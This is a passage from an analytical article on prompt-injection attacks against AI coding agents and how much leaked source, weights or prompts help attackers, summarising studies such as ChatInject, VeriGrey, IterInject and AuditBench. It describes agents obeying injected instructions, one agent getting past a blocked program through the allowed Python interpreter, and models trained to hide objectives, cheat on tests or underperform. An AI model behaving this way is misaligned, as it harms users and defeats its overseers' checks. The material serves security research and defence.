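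Adversa AI later reported a related weakness, which it named TrustFall, in four coding agents. A downloaded project could run its own code outside the sandbox after the user pressed a single key. Since the weakness affects several products, much of the danger seems to come from coding agents' shared design of trusting the files in any project they open.

### Malware, and the forecast of better injections

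The clearest harm after the leak came from malware disguised as the leaked code and had little to do with the code itself. Trend Micro found that criminals were offering fake copies on GitHub within 24 hours. People who searched for the leaked source could land on a convincing page, download a large archive and run the program inside. The program installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer.

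Trend Micro identified 104 repositories that appeared within a week of the leak and used related keywords. It confirmed that two of them distributed malware, but gives no number of victims. The same criminals had probably been running the operation since February under the names of more than 25 other products, so the leak gave them a new lure, but they "did not need the source code itself", according to Trend Micro.

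An attack on the same day is easy to confuse with the leak, but InfoQ describes the two as unrelated. For about three hours on 31 March, npm carried malicious versions of axios, a software library with no connection to the news outlet. Claude Code depends on axios, so anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during those hours may have received malware.

Trend Micro also predicts that the leak will lead to better prompt injections. It calls the code a "prompt injection blueprint" because attackers can now read the wording, order and structure of the safety instructions, and could design text to fit them. The argument is plausible, but Trend Micro did not write or test any such injection, or compare success rates with and without the leaked code. The article also introduces Trend Micro's own product for governing AI agents. The company's broader prediction, that people would search the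 code for ordinary software flaws, has better support, since Adversa did so within days.

Bischoping, quoted in Salmon, is more measured. She calls the leaked code "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but a meaningful insight into how Claude Code handles input and resists abuse. She also expects attackers to build tools that behave like Claude Code while stealing data. Unlike the fake downloads, which used only the leak's name, these tools would make use of the leaked source itself.

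The leaked code also began to go out of date immediately. Anthropic lists 18 releases between 1 and 18 April, and at least six of them changed the permission checks. The general design probably changes more slowly than individual checks, so knowing how Claude Code assembles its input may stay useful longer than knowing about a particular bug.

To tie a later injection attack on Claude Code to the leak, investigators would need to show that the attacker relied on something only the original source revealed, such as a comment or an unreleased check. A match with the wording of the system prompt would prove little, because every installed copy of Claude Code already contained the prompt.

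## Exploitable biases and how they are found

Adversa found its flaw in Claude Code by noticing an assumption in the leaked source, but most of the tendencies that attackers use arise in training and do not appear in any source file. Researchers have found them by inspecting weights, reading tokenizer files and, very often, sending a model many inputs and counting the results. How much a leak helps therefore depends on the kind of tendency the attacker is looking for.

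### What makes a bias exploitable

An exploitable bias is a tendency that an attacker can predict and use. The word "bias" also has two older meanings. In statistics, it is the gap between the average of a method's estimates and the true value, as with a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. Social bias is unequal treatment of people based on their group, as when a hiring model ranks the same CV lower under a foreign name. A software bug, by contrast, is behaviour that a program's developers did not intend.

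An exploitable bias need not be a fault. Developers train models to follow instructions, and prompt injection depends on that intended behavior more than on any fault. To exploit a tendency, an attacker must be able to predict it, trigger it with text that reaches the model, and gain something from the result. A tendency to flatter everyone, for example, is predictable but won't make a model forward an invoice to the attacker.

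The categories do overlap. The Claude Code flaw was a bug and an exploitable bias at once. In tests by Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and small programs, one model flagged malicious programs 14 percentage points more often when the comments in them were in Russian. An attacker can use that tendency by choosing another language, and an honest programmer who comments in Russian may suffer false alarms because of it. (Cloudflare tested only malicious or abusive programs, so it did not measure the false alarms.)

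### Imitated role markers

Because the instruction hierarchy depends on markers, an attacker who imitates the markers of a higher-priority message may gain some of its priority. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much this imitation helps an attack. They placed the same malicious requests in tool results both as plain text and formatted to resemble system and user messages in the target model's own chat template. They used three of AgentDojo's four domains and a second benchmark for agents, InjecAgent.

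Across six open-weight models, the average attack success rate rose from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. The agents also completed fewer of their users' own tasks. Kimi-K2's completion rate fell from 71.5% to 35.0%, which might lead a user to notice that something was wrong.

The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5's rate rose from 0% to 57.3%, while Grok-2's rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template has only light separators between messages, so imitating them gives an injection little added authority. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-2's rate on AgentDojo tripled.

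The attacker in these tests knew the template but not the user's request or the agent's prompts. To see how much the template mattered, Chang and colleagues also attacked models with markers from other models' templates. These attacks succeeded more often when the borrowed template was more similar to the target's own. But closed models whose templates are not public, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were vulnerable too. The attack also still worked when the markers were changed in ways that would defeat a rule-based filter, so the models seem to respond to text that resembles the markers, not only exact copies.

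A leaked template would help an attacker target the bias more precisely, but an attacker can discover the bias through queries alone, without the weights, and developers of open-weight models usually publish their templates. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but Edelman and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 5 showed that the weakness has lasted.

### Claimed authority, position and repetition

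Imitation can work without markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model infers who wrote a passage largely from its style, its position and its statements about itself. To test this, they needed to read the model's internal state, which normally mixes these cues. A user's message has user markers and also reads like a question, so a classifier trained on ordinary conversations could be detecting either.

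They got around this by taking web text that was not conversation and wrapping identical passages in the markers of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer, and tool result. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the network's internal activity. For a token t with internal activity h_t, its output includes

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

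which is the classifier's probability that the token belongs to a user's message. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

Ye and colleagues then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool markers, as happens when an attacker writes a user-style command on a web page. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four open-weight models they tested, although it should have fallen to around zero if the markers determined how the models interpreted the text internally.

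Simply claiming that text came from the user had a similar effect. The researchers hid one fixed command in web pages using 212 different framings. Those that said the text came from the user made up 24% of the framings but all of the top 5% by Userness. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The link between Userness and obedience held after they controlled for which role each framing claimed, although a framing might still raise both for some other reason, such as making the command more conspicuous.

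An attack's success depends on the style of its text as well as the claims it makes. In a separate test, the researchers took text that imitated a model's private reasoning and rewrote it in neutral prose, keeping the argument the same, and attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

The classifier results may also explain why system prompts become less effective as they get longer. The further a token was from the start of the input, the less it registered as system text, and inserting more system markers did not reverse this. Someone with a leaked system prompt could see which rules come late and might be easier to override, though this is inferred from the classifier results and has not been measured in an attack.

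Anyone who can get text in front of a model can try a framing, but building such a classifier requires the weights. The weights also help explain why a framing works. An attacker who has them could measure Userness before the model generates anything, rank framings privately, and send only the best.

Cloudflare studied claims of authority and repetition only by querying models. In March 2026, its threat researchers found a script on its hosting service containing thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was safe. To test whether such notices work, they inserted notices in various amounts and languages into 100 programs known to be malicious or abusive, then asked seven models to judge the results. The study made 18,400 calls to four cheaper models and three flagship models, which Cloudflare does not name.

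A moderate number of notices helped the attacker, lowering one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Large numbers mostly backfired because several models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. The length of the file mattered more than the content of the notices. When a few malicious lines sat inside a very large amount of harmless library code, the models missed most of them with or without notices.

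Cloudflare also found that average detection fell from 67% to 53% when notices made up only a small share of a file. The notices may not account for the whole drop, because such files tend to be long, and long files were hard for the models anyway.

An earlier round using short code excerpts had suggested that the notices were counterproductive against most of the cheaper models. Cloudflare reached its more mixed conclusion only after scattering notices through whole files. Querying a model requires no inside access, but it reveals only the biases that appear under the conditions tested.

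### Tokens the model rarely saw

Under-trained tokens are the clearest example of a weakness that shows in the weights. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller collection of text than the model's training data. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs of units into longer ones, so a string that is frequent in one odd document can end up with its own token. If the model's training data hardly contains that string, the model never learns what the token stands for, and may output a different word or gibberish when asked to repeat it. The best-known of these "glitch tokens", SolidGoldMagikarp, came from GPT-2's tokenizer.

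Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, locate such tokens by examining embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. In most models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. The exception is weight decay, a routine that steadily shrinks the numbers towards zero. An unseen token's embedding therefore keeps its small starting values or shrinks further. For each token i, the researchers compute the length of its input embedding:

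s_i = ‖E_in,i‖

The tokens with the lowest values are the suspects. This doesn't work for models that use one set of embeddings for both input and output, because each training step also adjusts the output embeddings of tokens that are absent from the text. But those adjustments push all the absent tokens in a similar direction. So the researchers take some tokens that they know to be unused, average their output embeddings to get a reference u, and measure how far each token's direction is from it:

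d_i = 1 − (E_out,i · u) ÷ (‖E_out,i‖ × ‖u‖)

A value near zero means that the token's embedding points the same way as those of the unused tokens.

Land and Bartolo leave out tokens that cannot occur in normal input and those that hold only part of a character. They then use the model's weights to pick the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% across their test prompts. They checked the method on OLMo, whose training data is open, and found that the embeddings closely tracked how often each token had appeared in that data. Running the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, and testing only the 993 most suspicious found 175 of them.

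Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary was severely under-trained. The number depended heavily on where the tokenizer came from. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200.

Land and Bartolo also extended their findings to closed models, with the help of a leak. An early version of the French company Mistral's "medium" model had leaked under the name miqu. The leaked model suggested that Mistral had built "medium" on Meta's Llama 2, whose weights are public. When the researchers queried the commercial model with strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, it could not repeat them.

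Tokenizer code helped researchers find tokens that cause failures, even without the target model's weights. Anthropic included a tokenizer for Claude 2 in its developer toolkit. Land and Bartolo searched its vocabulary for long tokens that exist mainly as fragments of even longer ones, and some of these caused failures in Claude 2.1. None caused failures in Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokenizer. For OpenAI's models, published tokenizers and open-weight models that share them provided a list of candidate strings, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them.

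The same method can be tried on some newer models. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation of its open-weight models, their tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. Anyone can therefore rank the tokens of those closed models by how gpt-oss represents them. The ranking would be a guess that has to be confirmed by querying the closed models, since they may have been trained on different data.

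Later researchers developed other search methods. *GlitchHunter*, as *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes it, looks for dense clusters of unusual embeddings, and *GlitchMiner* uses gradients to find tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what follows. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* also examines the opposite problem, using the weights of a small Qwen model to identify groups of objectionable words that probably appeared too often in the training data.

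In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in each model's vocabulary. They asked the model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B had 22,026 glitch tokens, or 17% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4%. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition, because a model can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise handles well.

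In principle, this kind of test requires only queries and a list of the vocabulary. But testing every token in Llama 3.1 with three queries each would take about 385,000 queries, while an attacker with access to the weights could use them to rank the tokens first and test only a few thousand candidates.

It is less clear how a prompt injection attacker would use the result. An under-trained token mostly makes a model fail, which suits someone who wants to disrupt an agent's work, but an attacker who wants a payment needs the agent to keep working. Land and Bartolo warn that such tokens might help people get past guardrails, but they cite earlier research for this and did not measure it. The bias is also fairly easy to repair. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with an equivalent sequence of ordinary tokens before it reached the model, which fixed 85% of them on average across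 ten models without changing the weights.

### Assumptions in the harness

A coding agent's harness can create a bias that the model alone would not have. As in Adversa's scenario, the danger comes from the files of a downloaded project. Here, those files tell the agent which software packages to install and where to get them, and installing a package can immediately run its code.

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, built twelve projects around this risk. Each project's trap was a misspelled package name, an untrusted download source, a version with a known vulnerability, a poisoned build setting or a misleading error message. They gave the same neutral request to nine harness-model combinations, drawn from four harnesses (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor) and seven models. They ran each trap 10 or 30 times per combination, and counted an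 attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the bad package before installing it.

The agents were much better at judging package names than package sources. They caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run, though some installed packages whose names were plausible variants of real ones. Most combinations installed packages from untrusted sources, with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code as the main exception. No agent refused a version with a known vulnerability in 270 runs. Yet every combination rejected an installation that an error message suggested, so the agents were not following every instruction. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that models do not treat an instruction as suspicious when it comes from a file that normally contains such instructions.

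The models had the relevant knowledge, since they could describe the vulnerabilities when asked about them directly. In a smaller test with one package, an explicit instruction to check versions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10.

The researchers then kept the model and the project the same and changed only the harness. With an untrusted source on the local machine, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. With an untrusted source on the public internet, Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack in none of 10 runs in Claude Code but in all 10 in Copilot CLI. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

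Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to a checkpoint in Claude Code before commands run, and the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's system prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but the two harnesses differ in many ways, and the experiment didn't test those differences separately. None of the four harnesses automatically checks a package's name, source or version, so they all rely on the model or a person to do it.

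Reading a harness's code would quickly show that the check is missing. It would not show that the same model catches an attack in one harness and misses it in another, which the researchers learned by running the products. Customers can run them too, so discovering this bias didn't require a leak. (Some of these traps are also closer to fraud than to prompt injection in the usual sense, because the agent is doing what the user asked and simply relies on bad directions.)

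### Whether inside access helps find a hidden tendency

Someone who can only run the system can find all of these biases except under-trained tokens. But researchers can't count the biases that nobody has found, so it's hard to judge how well any search method works. To get around this, they plant a tendency in a model, train the model to hide it, and see which auditors find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective related to exploiting flaws in how training rewards models. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also mentions a contest by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. A contest between a handful of teams can't cleanly separate the value of access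 from the teams' skill, and nobody can repeat it with the same teams once they know the answer.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, scepticism about AI regulation, and a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The investigator did 16 runs for each combination of target and tool.

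With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were all ones that Sheshadri and colleagues class as black-box:

- Text completion, in which the target continues raw text without a chat template, reached 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message instead of its own, reached 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the target's answer, reached 51.6%.

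White-box tools, which read or alter the network's internal activity, did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered target often confessed to faults it did not have.

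The three successful tools are labeled "black-box", but they all give the auditor more control over the model's input or output than an ordinary chat window does. Anyone with the weights has that control automatically, while a paying customer has it only if the provider offers it. The tools' success is therefore weaker evidence that weights add little than it first appears. Stolen weights allow an attacker both to run a model in unusual ways and to study its internals, and the results suggest that the first is more productive.

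Automation mattered at least as much as access. The three best tools used another model to write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three methods did no better than chat. It often failed to use them, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never called it.

The same weakness in the investigator may have limited the white-box tools. In one case, the model under study cheated on programming tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into recognisable features, pointed to programming-contest problems, but the investigator still missed the cheating. In another case, the same tool raised detection of the bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. A more capable investigator might make better use of such clues.

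Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a study in which access to a model's internals helped more. Minder and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and could infer the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than by prompting. An attacker could do this with a company's fine-tuned version of a public model, but would first need the company's weights.

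### From auditors to attackers

Unlike an auditor, an attacker can exploit a model's tendency without identifying it. Chang and colleagues, for example, could attack closed models with forged markers without knowing what those models' templates looked like. An attacker can also stop at the first exploitable weakness, while the investigator in *AuditBench* gets no credit for finding a fault other than the planted one.

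In other respects the auditor's job is easier than the attacker's. The auditor knows there is something to find, can send the target any message, and can set its system prompt, whereas an attacker using indirect injection can only place text where an agent may read it. An attacker who finds a tendency may also be unable to use it. None of the 14 planted behaviours is a habit of obeying instructions in tool results, and a slant on Russian foreign policy, for example, would not help an attacker steal a password.

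White-box tools may do worse on biases that grew out of ordinary training than on planted behaviours, because the narrow fine-tuning used to plant a behaviour tends to leave compact traces inside the network. But *AuditBench* trained its models to resist questioning, and developers have no reason to train a model to conceal that it responds to forged role markers. For natural biases of that kind, *AuditBench* probably understates how much an outsider can learn by querying.

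## Knowing the agent's code, prompts and tools

An attacker can exploit a model's tendency to obey forged role markers only if the harness passes the attacker's text to the model and then runs the resulting tool calls. The harness's code, prompts and tool definitions describe both steps, including how the harness labels outside text and which actions need approval. The Claude Code leak of March 2026 gave outsiders this kind of grey-box knowledge.

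### Influencing the model and getting the action done

An injection first has to make the model take up the attacker's task. The agent then has to carry the task out. The chance of success is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(influence) × P(execution | influence)

The second factor is the chance that the action happens once the model has accepted the task. It drops when the model picks a command that fails, or when the harness blocks one that would have worked.

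Inside knowledge can help an attacker persuade the model, or choose a request that will go through once the model is persuaded. An attacker who knows how an email assistant labels message bodies may be able to write text that the model mistakes for the user's own words. If the attacker also knows that the assistant needs approval to email a new address but not an existing contact, they can choose a request that avoids the approval step, though this doesn't make the model easier to persuade.

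Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, ran a small set of tests on coding agents and classed intermediate results as "mixed". Typically, in these cases, the malicious instruction reached the model and reappeared on the screen, but the agent did not act on it. Gore also tested tool restrictions, which can still help after an injection has affected the model's output. For example, an agent that cannot run delete commands will not delete files even if the model generates such a command.

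Restricting which tools an agent can use works only if the attacker needs a tool that the user's task does not. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with a decision inside the user's task instead of replacing the task. A tool restriction policy reduced the attack success rate only slightly, from 17.0% to 15.4%. The attacks mostly used tools that the task already required and changed the values passing through them. For this kind of attack, a leaked tool list is useful mainly for showing what the agent does routinely.

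When the agent reads the injected text may matter too. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a test on GPT-4o-mini that placed the injection in the result of one of the first five tool calls. The success rate was 60% at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and zero at the fourth and fifth. Each position had only 20 trials, and the fourth and fifth calls lay beyond the agent's normal sequence, so the zeros may partly mean that the agent finished before reading the text. Leaked code shows which tools a harness offers, but the model chooses the order in which to call them. An attacker would have to run the agent to learn what it usually reads first.

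### Prompts that attackers can get without a leak

Because every copy of a coding agent has the same prompt, an attacker can extract it from a private copy. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) did this by adding a custom tool to the agent. The agent disclosed its instructions while filling in the tool's inputs, though it might have refused a direct request for the prompt.

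Internal prompts can help an attacker. *QueryIPI* (2025) describes an automated search that used the leaked prompts of coding agents to write malicious tool descriptions. Harnesses normally include tool descriptions in the model's input whatever the user asks, so the attacker did not need to know the user's request. The attacks worked in simulation and then on real coding agents. This is good evidence that internal prompts can guide a successful attack, but weaker evidence that they were necessary, because a search without them might also have found a working attack.

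### Tests that vary what the attacker knows

Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 whether knowing the user's and model's names helps an injection succeed. They concluded that injections benefit "only marginally" from side information about the system or the victim. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) followed the same design and also found a small gain, 4.1%, from correct names. Wrong guesses had halved the success rate in the 2024 test but lowered it only slightly in the later one.

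Debenedetti and colleagues also considered attackers who know the agent's tool-calling interface, and AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each attacker's task so that others can build such attacks. The results on names do not measure how much more that knowledge would help an attacker.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, gave the attacker far more information. A model wrote each injection using the user's request, the relevant documents and a correct answer. When the target was an agent, the attacking model also had the tool descriptions and part of the starting data. It never had access to the target's weights. The injections were designed to produce results that closely resembled the correct one, such as a recurring payment of 51 instead of 50.

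The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and allowed three attempts per case. On every model, the tailored injections succeeded more often than stock injections with fixed goals. On language tasks such as answering questions, tailoring raised the success rate of injections meant to produce a wrong answer by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, rose from 3.2% to 36.7%.

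But the attacker's goal changed along with its knowledge. A model may be more likely to make a slightly wrong payment than to change the user's password, whatever the attacker knows. The injection writer also knew the user's request and a correct answer, neither of which a leaked harness contains.

To measure how much a leaked harness helps an attacker, a study would need to compare two attackers with the same goals, method and number of attempts, only one of whom had the system prompt and tool definitions. None of these studies makes that comparison. Chang and colleagues came closer for one component, the chat template, by comparing a model's own template with templates borrowed from other models.

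### VeriGrey

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and watching for failures. A grey-box fuzzer also records which branches of the code each input reaches, and keeps the inputs that reach new branches so that it can alter them further. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to agents. An agent's harness runs much the same code whatever the model outputs, so code branches are a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and *VeriGrey* recorded the sequence of tool calls instead.

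Their program, VeriGrey, works as follows:

1. It wraps each of the agent's tools in a small piece of code that logs the tool's name and arguments.
2. It runs the agent on a user's task with a stock injection for each of the attacker's goals.
3. A language model rewrites an injection that failed, after seeing its text and the tool calls that followed.
4. The agent runs again with the new version. If the attacker's goal is met, VeriGrey saves the injection as a vulnerability. If the attempt fails but produces a new sequence of tool calls, the injection joins the pool for further rewriting.
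5. Injections that led to a new tool, a new step from one tool to another, or a new sequence get more rewrites.

The rewriting follows a strategy that Zhang and colleagues call context bridging, which makes the attacker's task look like a necessary step in the user's task. For example, if the user wants a bug fixed, the injection makes the fix appear to depend on reading a certain private file.

For comparison, the researchers built a black-box fuzzer modelled on AgentVigil, whose code was not available. It also uses a language model to rewrite injections, but without context bridging. It ignores the tool calls, keeps every version and rewrites each one once. Both programs could run the agent up to 100 times for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which had an average of 8.7 attacker's goals each.

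With GPT-4.1, the share of goals achieved rose from 37.7% to 70.7%. The "33%" gain in the paper's abstract is therefore 33 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 88%. Runs of VeriGrey without tool-call feedback and without context bridging make it possible to estimate where the gain came from.

| Version tested with GPT-4.1 | Tool-call feedback | Context bridging | Attacker's goals achieved |
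|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | No | No | 37.7% |
| VeriGrey without context bridging | Yes | No | 44.0% |
| VeriGrey without feedback | No | Yes | 59.6% |
| Full VeriGrey | Yes | Yes | 70.7% |

Feedback added 6.3 points without context bridging and 11.1 points with it, or roughly a fifth to a third of the gain. Most of the rest came from better rewriting. This split is approximate because the baseline and the version without context bridging may differ in other details of how they rewrite. The paper reports that removing context bridging lowered the result by 25.8 points, but its own figures give 26.7.

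Feedback mattered most for the goals that AgentDojo rates as hard, many of which require several tool calls. Without feedback, success on those goals fell from 43.3% to 21.6%. This is consistent with feedback mainly helping with execution, because an agent that follows the injected instructions has more chances to make a mistake on a long task.

A goal counts as achieved if even one run succeeds, so these percentages are not ordinary attack success rates. The gain was also smaller on the other models, at 10.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.1 for Qwen3 235B. The researchers tested the separate components only on GPT-4.1. All three models date from 2025.

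Little of VeriGrey's advantage depends on having the source code. Context bridging uses the user's task, which is not in any of the developer's files. The rewriting instructions describe this task as a guess, but the published algorithm passes the actual task to the rewriting step. Feedback requires a running copy of the agent and a record of its tool calls. Zhang and colleagues designed VeriGrey for developers testing their own agents, but anyone who installs a coding agent can usually watch its tool calls too. Readable source code would make it easier to add the logging.

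### When persuasion is not enough

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, whose code is public. They set ten goals for the attacker and let the agent act without approval. VeriGrey achieved nine and the baseline achieved six. All three extra successes used a gap in the harness, which confined many of its tools to the project folder but not the tool that runs commands. Someone reading the code could have spotted this gap, but VeriGrey's search found a way through it by trial and error.

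One of the three goals was to copy the user's login keys. VeriGrey twice persuaded the agent to try, as the agent's recorded reasoning confirmed, but the copying failed. The agent used a different command each time, and eventually one worked. VeriGrey missed only one goal. The agent often tried to comply with that injection, but it never installed an extra program that the task required and the injection did not mention. An attacker with inside knowledge of the missing program could have asked the agent to install it, and might then have succeeded.

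Restricting the agent's tools removed most of VeriGrey's lead over the baseline. On a third of AgentDojo, the researchers had the model list the tools needed for the user's task before starting it, and blocked all others. VeriGrey's success rate fell from 69.7% to 17.4% and the baseline's from 41.2% to 12.8%. The gap shrank from 28.5 percentage points to 4.6 because more persuasive injections gained little when the agent could not use the tools they required.

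In a separate test on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users extend with downloadable "skills", the researchers took ten malicious skills from a public collection. Only one worked as published. After VeriGrey rewrote them, eight worked with GPT-5.2, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and all ten with Kimi-K2.5. In one case, OpenClaw identified the likely attack but still ran the attacker's command. The researchers compared the rewritten skills only with the originals, so the test does not show how much tool-call feedback contributed.

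### IterInject and Claude Code

In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked the Claude Code harness with a similar loop of testing and rewriting. They describe their attacker as black-box, with no access to the system prompt, the user's request or the weights. But the attacker can see the agent's tool calls and their results, and VeriGrey counts as grey-box because it uses that same information.

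The researchers ran Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.1, a model from another company, and set the harness to approve every tool call. The user asked for a summary of a text file that contained the attacker's injection. The attacker had nine goals at three levels: leaking information, carrying out a one-off action such as a network request, and making a lasting change to files or memory.

IterInject starts from templates that disguise the instruction in various ways. After each attempt, rules label the result as a success, a partial success, detected or ignored. Claude Opus 4.5 then rewrites the injection using that label and the history of earlier attempts.

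The full method succeeded on five of the nine goals and partly succeeded on three more. The plain instruction and a version that a model had disguised once, without feedback, each succeeded on one. Templates alone and refinement alone each succeeded on two. The full method fully achieved all three goals at the information level and two of the three one-off actions, but none of the lasting changes.

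The comparison of five with one shows what repeated attempts can achieve, but the full method made far more of them, trying 39 templates on each goal, refining each up to ten times, and counting the best result. Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's permission boundaries protect local commands better than outbound requests. This is hard to reconcile with a setup that approved every tool call automatically, and the difference may have come from the model instead.

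IterInject used internal knowledge of Claude Code, despite its stated threat model. The researchers wrote 12 of the 39 templates after reverse-engineering Claude Code's system prompt and message formats. Those templates imitate features such as the harness's tool results and its notices about approved plans. The other 27 came from a general catalogue of injection methods.

| Templates | Success on all nine goals | Success without the easiest goal |
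|---|---|---|
| General | 28 of 243 (11.5%) | 5 of 216 (2.3%) |
| Specific to Claude Code | 18 of 108 (16.7%) | 8 of 96 (8.3%) |

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether knowing a harness helps. It points towards a modest benefit, but the difference across all nine goals could easily be due to chance. The gap is larger when the easiest goal is excluded, but that comparison is based on only 13 successes. The attempts were also not independent, because the optimiser could see successful injections from earlier templates. A general template worked best for four of the five goals that IterInject achieved.

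The researchers obtained the prompt and formats without leaked source, by intercepting traffic between Claude Code and the model service. Anyone who could run the program and inspect its messages could therefore have gained the benefit they measured. The result might differ with Anthropic's own models, which may respond more strongly to Claude Code's formats or be better at detecting forgeries of them.

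### What researchers did with the recovered source

The leaked code also helped researchers who study protections. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 coding agent harnesses and sorted their security mechanisms into ten types. The paper listed Claude Code among the open-source harnesses and used a public mirror of the source recovered from its npm package.

The researchers could establish much more when they had access to source code. They could not determine whether a protection existed, or whether it was on by default, in 53.1% of their ratings for closed-source products, compared with 15.9% for the open-source group. The recovered code probably let them settle some questions about Claude Code that would otherwise have stayed open, although it was five months old by the study's cutoff date of 31 August.

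The researchers then tested nine of the ten mechanisms on six harnesses, all running the model GLM-5.2. They built 23 programming tasks and planted misleading instructions in places such as documentation, tool descriptions and stored records. Where a harness allowed it, they ran the same task and attack once with a protection on and once with it off. Programs checked how much of the user's task the agent completed and which of the attacker's intended effects occurred.

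For Claude Code, a second model reviewed actions in place of the person who would normally approve them.

| Protection in Claude Code | Attack checks met, off → on | User's task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Review of actions before they run | 100.0% → 43.3% | 93.8% → 94.6% |
| Network isolation | 100.0% → 0.0% | 93.6% → 65.5% |
| List of allowed commands | 100.0% → 23.3% | 100.0% → 94.5% |
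| List of forbidden commands | 40.0% → 5.0% | 95.0% → 99.3% |
| Permissions for external tools | 81.7% → 66.7% | 73.2% → 77.4% |
| Limits on file locations | 97.5% → 97.5% | 82.5% → 85.6% |
| Read-only mode | 15.0% → 0.0% | 75.0% → 37.2% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 66.7% → 50.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |

The same kind of protection can work in one harness and have no effect in another. Limits on file locations made no difference in Claude Code, but in OpenAI's Codex CLI they reduced the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. An attacker who can read or test the harness can find out whether a protection works there. The rows cannot be used to rank the protections, because each was tested with different tasks and attacks. The figures for Claude Code also come from its harness running a substitute model, so they do not show how often attacks succeed against the product Anthropic sells.

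Most of these protections limit what the agent can execute, whereas a filter for injected instructions tries to keep them from influencing the agent. Zhu and colleagues could compare results with and without such a filter in only one harness, gptme, where it reduced the attacker's success rate only from 26.7% to 23.3%. The filter looks for explicit injection patterns and adds warnings, so it does little against an instruction that reads like an ordinary step in the work.

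The study compares protections, not attackers with and without the source code, but one case bears on what an attacker needs to know. Qwen Code, another of the six harnesses, blocked an unauthorised checking program that the planted instructions had described as required. The agent then ran the program through the Python interpreter, which was on the list of allowed commands. An attacker who had read the rules could have included this workaround in the planted instructions, but in this run the model found it without being told.

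## Searching for injections with and without the weights

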